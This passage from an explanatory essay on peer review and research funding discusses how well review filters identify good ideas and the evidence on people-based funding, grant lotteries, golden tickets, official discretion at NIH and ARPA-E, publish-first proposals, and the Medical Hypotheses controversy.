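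Counting rejected discoveries doesn't show which filter a field uses either. The informative filter rejects five right ideas for every thousand ideas submitted, and the uninformative one rejects nine or ten. But a larger field that used the informative filter on 1,900 ideas would also reject nine or ten right ones, and historians would find just as many scandals. The filters differ clearly in the ideas they accept. An idea that passes the informative filter is about nine times as likely to be right as it was before, while passing the uninformative filter doesn't change the likelihood.

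Even the informative filter may be too strict. It rejects about 945 ideas, five of which are right, so a funder that tested all the rejected ideas would run about 190 tests for each right one it recovered. That would be wasteful if a right idea were worth only a little more than a test costs, but worthwhile if one of the five led to a vaccine that could stop a pandemic.

### Data that could tell the filters apart

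A funder could usually tell these two filters apart by testing 50 of the ideas that had passed. It would find three or more right ideas about 85 per cent of the time if the filter was informative, and about 1 per cent of the time if it wasn't. It would also have to test a random sample of rejected ideas, because if one unconventional idea in ten were right in that field, an uninformative filter would pass just as many right ideas. Only testing the rejected ideas would show that they were right just as often.

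Finding out how many right ideas the filter loses would take much more work. About 1 in 190 rejected ideas is right under the informative filter, compared with 1 in 100 under the uninformative filter. A funder would need to test roughly 3,000 rejected ideas to tell those rates apart reliably.

The tests would also need results that don't depend on the opinion of the experts who rejected the idea. Marshall could check whether his patients healed, and Capecchi could check whether the DNA found its matching sequence. A dispute like the one over continental drift in the 1920s would have to wait for better instruments, because no measurement available then could settle it.

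Historians could follow every submission that a panel or journal received in a given year, instead of starting with prizewinning work. Siler, Lee and Bero took this approach with manuscripts at three medical journals. Campanario suggests using the archives of journals that rejected Nobel-winning papers, though he expects confidentiality to make this difficult. Those archives would need to include forgotten papers as well as famous ones. For grant proposals, even complete archives would not show what the rejected projects would have found with funding. A funder could learn that only by paying for some of them.

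## What happens when the filter is changed or removed?

Long, flexible funding for individual scientists seems to produce more outstanding research, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other change to the filter. Funders have also tried lotteries, golden tickets and officials who can overrule a panel, but they know more about whether applicants like these changes than about whether better ideas get through. People who disagree about abolishing review before publication rely mostly on evidence about how well review works now.

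| Change | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Long funding for people | Panels must judge untested projects and may punish early failure | Citations and topics of funded scientists, compared with similar scientists |
| Lottery above a quality threshold | Panels can't rank proposals of similar quality reliably | Applicant surveys and a small randomised trial of what winning a grant does |
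| Golden ticket | The panel mean buries divisive proposals | Interviews with and surveys of grant holders |
| Officials who can overrule a panel | Panels avoid risk | Short-term results of projects at one agency |
| No review before publication | Review is slow and costly, and gives editors great power | Studies of existing review, but no direct comparison |

### Paying for people instead of projects

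The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds selected biomedical scientists and lets them decide what to work on. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, was lenient at the first renewal, and gave those who lost their appointment reduced funding for about two more years. Terms now last seven years. NIH's standard grant funds a particular project, usually for three to five years, and scientists whose results disappoint may struggle to renew it.

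*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared how the work of 73 HHMI investigators changed over time with how the work of 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards changed. The prize winners mostly relied on NIH funding, and the study gave more weight to those whose earlier records looked most like those of the HHMI investigators.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took these extra failures as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, though people who publish 39 per cent more papers would probably have more failures anyway. A better sign of exploration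 is that the investigators' keywords changed more and became more novel.

The comparison has two weaknesses. HHMI may have spotted scientists who were about to do exceptional work, even though their earlier records didn't show it. Its investigators also received more money and prestige along with their freedom, so the study can't show which mattered most. Still, Wang calls it the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work.

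The HHMI approach avoids the difficulty in Gross and Bergstrom's model. A scientist who gives a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true can test it even if her peers give it 5 per cent, because she needs their approval only to be selected, not for each project. HHMI relies on eminent scientists to judge candidates by their records, and they would probably not have chosen Karikó in 1995, when her university demoted her. Selecting people who have already shown that they work hard also makes it safer for HHMI to tolerate failure. A funder that offered the same terms to everyone would have less protection against people who do very little.

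### Lotteries above a threshold

The Health Research Council of New Zealand explained in the NZ Herald that it created its Explorer Grants in 2013 because innovative applications kept failing in its ordinary competitions, where reviewers thought them too risky. The grants are worth up to NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over two years and make up about 2 per cent of the council's spending.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme worked in its first years. Three panel members read a six-page application without the applicant's name. Each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable. A spreadsheet gave a random number to each application with at least two yes votes, and the council funded them in order of those numbers until the money ran out.

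Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panels declined 308, another 30 lost in the draw, and 56 won grants. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford to fund every application the panels had approved, so the draw had no effect. Most rejections therefore still came from a majority vote of experts. If each panel member independently approved 30 per cent of applications, about 22 per cent would get the two votes they needed, which matches the share that got through. If one vote were enough, 66 per cent would enter the draw. The real increase would be smaller, because panel members tend to like some of the same applications.

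The Health Research Council of New Zealand asks its panels to accept unproven ideas. Under its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), a transformative project "may be challenging to accept" and will probably lack supporting data. But a majority of the panel must also agree that the project is viable and likely to advance Māori health. The council makes the final decision considering government priorities, and it excludes basic research on biological mechanisms that doesn't show a path to better health. A proposal like Capecchi's in 1980, to test whether new DNA could find the matching sequence in a cell's genome, would have had to explain how it might help patients.

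### What the New Zealand draw has measured

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents thought a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent thought so for other grants. Among winners, 78 per cent approved of the lottery for Explorer Grants, compared with 44 per cent of applicants whom the panel had declined. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to take the survey replied.

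In the survey, 75 per cent of respondents said that the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on the application, although supporters of lotteries often say that applicants would waste less time if chance played a larger part. Applicants still had to convince the panel before they could enter the draw. They typically spent about ten days, compared with the 25 to 50 days that scientists report for proposals in general, but the short application form probably explains more of the difference than the lottery does.

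The draw also created a randomised trial, since only luck separated winners from losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). A grant might therefore have raised citations by as much as 43 per cent or lowered them by as much as 21 per cent. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, told Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre that the results were inconclusive but showed that such a trial was possible.

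Even a much larger trial of this kind would measure only how funding affects applicants a panel has already approved. To find out whether the panel turns away good ideas, the council would have to fund some applicants the panel had rejected.

### How much chance to allow

According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most funders that use lotteries, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, set a minimum standard and draw from the proposals that meet it. The paper criticizes this method because it can fund a proposal that barely meets the standard and reject one that is clearly better.

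How much quality is lost by drawing lots depends on how well scores predict quality. Suppose a funder can fund 13 per cent of proposals, and the correlation between scores and quality is 0.5. If it funds the highest-scoring proposals, their average quality will be 0.81 standard deviations above that of all proposals. If it draws lots among the best-scoring quarter, the figure is 0.64. With a correlation of 0.1, the two figures are 0.16 and 0.13, so drawing lots loses little when scores barely predict quality.

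The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) limits the loss from random selection by drawing lots only to break ties. It tried this in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers between 2018 and 2020, then extended it to all its schemes, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used*. SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* explains that panel members vote separately and see one another's scores only after everyone has voted. This should reduce the influence of other people's scores on evaluators, which Lane and colleagues found. A statistical method then ranks the proposals while allowing for random variation in the scores. If the funding line falls within a group of proposals of equal quality, the foundation may draw lots among them.

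Proposals near the funding cutoff are probably hard to tell apart. Wang describes an Australian analysis in which Graves and colleagues estimated how funding decisions would change if different reviewers had scored the same applications. Of the 620 funded grants, 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out. Only 9 per cent of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

When NIH's heart, lung and blood institute received extra stimulus money, it funded 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Wang reports no clear difference in citations per dollar between these grants and 458 that had met it. The 165 were smaller and shorter, which may make them look efficient, so the comparison doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, but it does suggest that funders lose little by choosing differently near the cutoff.

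A tie-break can't help an idea that most reviewers score well below the funding line, and many of the most novel proposals probably fall there. Other schemes use chance for different purposes. The British Academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors and applicants and to be fairer to under-represented groups. A German foundation for higher education drew lots before peer review, using outlines of at most 1,500 characters. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chances of success rose by almost a quarter. This is evidence of greater fairness, but it doesn't show whether the research was better or more novel.

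### Avin's argument for chance

The philosopher Shahar Avin gives a reason to use lotteries even where a panel could rank proposals reliably. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funding body to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape of research approaches. In one version of the simulation, the funder acts like a review panel and can judge only approaches close to work that scientists already know. In another, it gives out money at random. Random funding did significantly better on large landscapes, where much of the most valuable work may be too far from known work for the panel to judge.

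According to *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, Avin favours combining peer review with a lottery. The panel directs some of the money to established topics, and the lottery leads other scientists to unfamiliar ones. This division resembles Kitcher's, but the funder doesn't need to know which unconventional project has the best chance.

Avin (2018) acknowledges in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* that the models behind such arguments are fairly abstract. The results of earlier landscape models depended on the shape of the landscape and, in one case, on a programming error. The schemes now running also differ from the simulated lottery because their panels remove proposals they find unconvincing before the draw. In New Zealand, the removed proposals probably included many of the ideas that Avin argues a lottery should reach.

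### Golden tickets

The Villum Experiment, a programme run by a private Danish foundation, funds unconventional research and hides applicants' names from reviewers. Since 2017 it has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think.

Rejected proposals often have a supporter who could use a golden ticket to fund them. Wang examined votes from four sections of a Swiss funding competition and found that 53 of the 239 rejected proposals, or 22 per cent, had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

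A ticket helps a bold idea only if somebody on the panel believes in it. If one expert in ten shares an applicant's confidence, a panel of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such expert. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 5 per cent. Even then, the reviewer may use her ticket on another proposal. Tickets therefore address how panels combine scores, but do much less for an idea that almost the whole field finds implausible.

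Wang says that the published study of Villum's decisive vote used interviews and surveys to learn how grant holders perceived risk, so it can't show whether projects funded by a single reviewer's vote turned out better than the alternatives. Wang's own test on conference papers found no clear benefit from support by only one reviewer, but no reviewer in that test actually had a decisive vote.

The US National Science Foundation may provide better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and the foundation's 2027 budget request proposes trials across the agency. In September 2026, the foundation also announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how research works). However, according to Wang, the proposal for the trials doesn't include an evaluation of outcomes.

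In a fair trial, NSF could ask every reviewer to name the one proposal she would save, then fund a random half of these choices. It could spend the rest of the money on proposals that had just missed the funding line and compare the results several years later, since novel papers can take years to gain recognition. This would show whether a reviewer's single choice provides information that her ordinary scores don't.

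### Officials who can overrule the panel

A funder can also let one person choose, as the American energy research agency ARPA-E does. Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors favoured both proposals that reviewers called creative and proposals that reviewers disagreed about. This did not significantly reduce short-term performance, which may mean that the directors could tell which of the disputed proposals were good. But if reviewers' scores were a poor guide to later performance, almost any selection would have done about as well. Goldstein and Kearney also didn't compare the directors' choices with those that a lottery or a strict ranking would have made on the same budget.

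NIH is moving in the same direction on a much larger scale. About half of its institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff score that normally determined which applications they funded. In November 2025, NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines and to weigh reviewers' scores and comments alongside NIH's priorities, strategic plans and budgets. Its August 2026 proposal would go further by withholding the final scores from the officials who recommend projects for funding.

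NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) gives reasonable grounds for the change. NIH says that scores distinguish imperfectly between applications, and that officials may know things about the whole range of funded work that a panel doesn't. It also says that the change would bring it into line with other major funders, including NSF. Hesselberg and colleagues found that panel means have a reliability of about 0.5 at one funder, which supports the first point. An official who knows only which proposals are in the top quarter can choose an unusual one without having to explain why it was funded ahead of proposals with better scores.

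The same freedom lets officials choose for reasons unrelated to science. In the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous biomedical researcher, describes how this already looks to a reviewer. Some proposals with excellent scores went unfunded in 2026, while others with apparently weaker scores were funded. DrugMonkey wonders whether reviewers should now praise an applicant's youth or location, or adopt the administration's vocabulary, to get a good proposal funded. If they do, their comments will become less honest just as NIH wants officials to rely on them more.

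Political interference has recently affected U.S. science funding. Vergano (2026) reports in *Why U.S. science funding needs reform* that NIH terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025, with younger researchers and women losing a disproportionate share. A grant officer gave Michael Green, a doctoral student studying why sick people don't seek medical care, a week to remove "any DEI language" from his project, but couldn't tell him what that meant. Green removed the word "Black" and links to studies of discrimination, and was still waiting for his money four months later.

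These grants had already passed peer review, so good scores did not protect them. Publishing scores would make it easier to see when officials overrule a panel, though it wouldn't stop them. Under its proposal, NIH would still calculate the scores, so it could release them after making its decisions. Officials could still back unusual projects, and outsiders could check whether those choices did better than the panel's ranking.

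ARPA-E's results may not carry over to NIH. At ARPA-E, one programme director with technical expertise chooses among proposals for a defined goal, whereas NIH's institutes cover most of biomedicine and answer to political appointees. Giving officials discretion over funding protects new ideas only if those officials want to fund them and can recognise good ones.

### The case for publishing first and reviewing later

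Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose that journals stop holding papers back for review. Scientists would post their work online when they think it is ready, other scientists could comment, and authors could post improved versions. Journals would then choose from papers that were already public and could use reviewers to help them. The proposal does not cover grant review.

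They compare this system with the present one on several criteria and conclude that, on current evidence, it would do better on some and no worse on the others.

- **Speed.** Other scientists could build on a result immediately. Scientists would still want to publish quickly, because of the priority rule.
- **Time.** Scientists could choose which papers to read and criticise, instead of reviewing whatever an editor sends them.
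- **Money.** Heesen and Bright cite estimates of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article and about $10 to maintain one in a large online archive.
- **Fairness to women.** Some evidence suggests that women spend more time polishing papers because they expect harsher reviews. They would no longer have to satisfy a few gatekeepers before publishing.
- **Credit.** Careers would depend less on which journal accepted a paper and more on what scientists later made of it.

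Heesen and Bright don't think peer review does much to sort good papers from bad. They cite studies in which reviewers agreed little more often than chance would predict, and evidence that prestigious journals retract more papers and publish more exaggerated effects. Reviewers also rarely detect fraud, because they can't tell from reading a paper whether the author did the experiment.

Their argument about sorting is weaker than it looks, because reviewers who often disagree can still reach an informative combined verdict, as they did on average at the three medical journals that Siler, Lee and Bero studied. Even if journals are poor at spotting the very best papers, they may still save readers time by directing them away from weak ones.

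Unlike many critics of peer review, Heesen and Bright don't expect abolishing it before publication to make scientists much less conformist. A scientist who wants citations and prizes will still choose topics that her peers care about, even if she no longer needs their permission to publish. Journal rejection also doesn't seem to be the main way new ideas are lost, since the rejected papers in the famous cases usually appeared elsewhere. Capecchi and Karikó struggled mainly to get funding, which this reform wouldn't provide.

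### What readers would lose

Heesen and Bright concede that two problems might be serious. The first is that journalists and policymakers could lose a sign that at least one disinterested expert has found a paper worth publishing. Heesen and Bright reply that people already trust this sign too much, and that journals could still provide one after publication. Their second worry is that readers with no journals to guide them would pay even more attention to famous scientists, whereas a junior researcher can now win attention by publishing in a prestigious journal. But existing reviewers may favour famous authors too, and Heesen and Bright know of no evidence that settles which system would be worse.

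In *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the harm to knowledge from switching systems, the ways review before publication may prevent bias, and the harm that a larger number of papers could cause. The last objection is Polanyi's worry about journals filling up with bad work.

One answer to the worry about bad papers is that they do little harm because science depends on its best work. Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* compares them with junk mail, which people learn to ignore. This argument is more plausible in a small field where experts know one another's work than in medicine, where a doctor or patient may act on a paper that specialists would dismiss.

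Scientists in parts of mathematics and physics already read papers online long before journals publish them, much as Heesen and Bright propose. Those fields still function, but mathematicians can check a proof for themselves, and few members of the public make medical decisions based on a physics paper. Heesen and Bright knew of no detailed comparison of fields before and after such a change, so they don't base their argument on these examples.

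### The journal that published without referees

The journal *Medical Hypotheses* shows both the attraction and the danger of removing referees. The physiologist David Horrobin founded it in 1975 because he thought peer review suppressed new ideas. Its editor chose papers himself, looking for interesting, clearly expressed ideas, whether or not they were likely to be true. The commercial publisher Elsevier later owned the journal.

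In 2009 Bruce Charlton, the editor of *Medical Hypotheses*, accepted a paper by Peter Duesberg and several colleagues. Duesberg, a molecular biologist, had long denied that HIV causes AIDS. He and his colleagues disputed estimates that South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs had caused more than 300,000 deaths. A specialist AIDS journal had already rejected the paper. AIDS researchers protested, and some asked the US National Library of Medicine to remove *Medical Hypotheses* from its index.

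Elsevier withdrew the paper, saying its opinions could damage public health. It then sent the paper to outside experts, who recommended rejection. The publisher told Charlton to introduce peer review. He refused because he thought it would destroy the journal's purpose, and Elsevier dismissed him in May 2010. His successor brought in referees.

*Peer review versus editorial review and their role in innovative science* (2012) argues for returning to editorial review. According to the paper, referees are useful for catching poor methods, especially in experimental work. But a speculative hypothesis has no experiment to check, so referees are more likely to judge it by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Innovative ideas would then disappear or come to resemble conventional ones, and the journal could no longer serve its purpose.

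Elsevier had a strong case against this paper. By 2009, overwhelming evidence showed that HIV causes AIDS and that antiretroviral drugs save lives, so the paper revived a claim that tests had already refuted. Officials in South Africa had acted on such claims, and people had died. But Elsevier's remedy applied to every hypothesis the journal might publish, including harmless ones. The publisher could have kept editorial selection for most submissions and sent only those directly relevant to medical treatment to experts.

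The dispute was also about what readers take publication to mean. Charlton's journal told readers that it printed speculation, but a paper in an indexed journal from a major publisher can look like established science to outsiders. Heesen and Bright's system would make the distinction clearer, because posting a paper online would no longer imply that anyone had approved it, though Duesberg and his colleagues could still have posted theirs.
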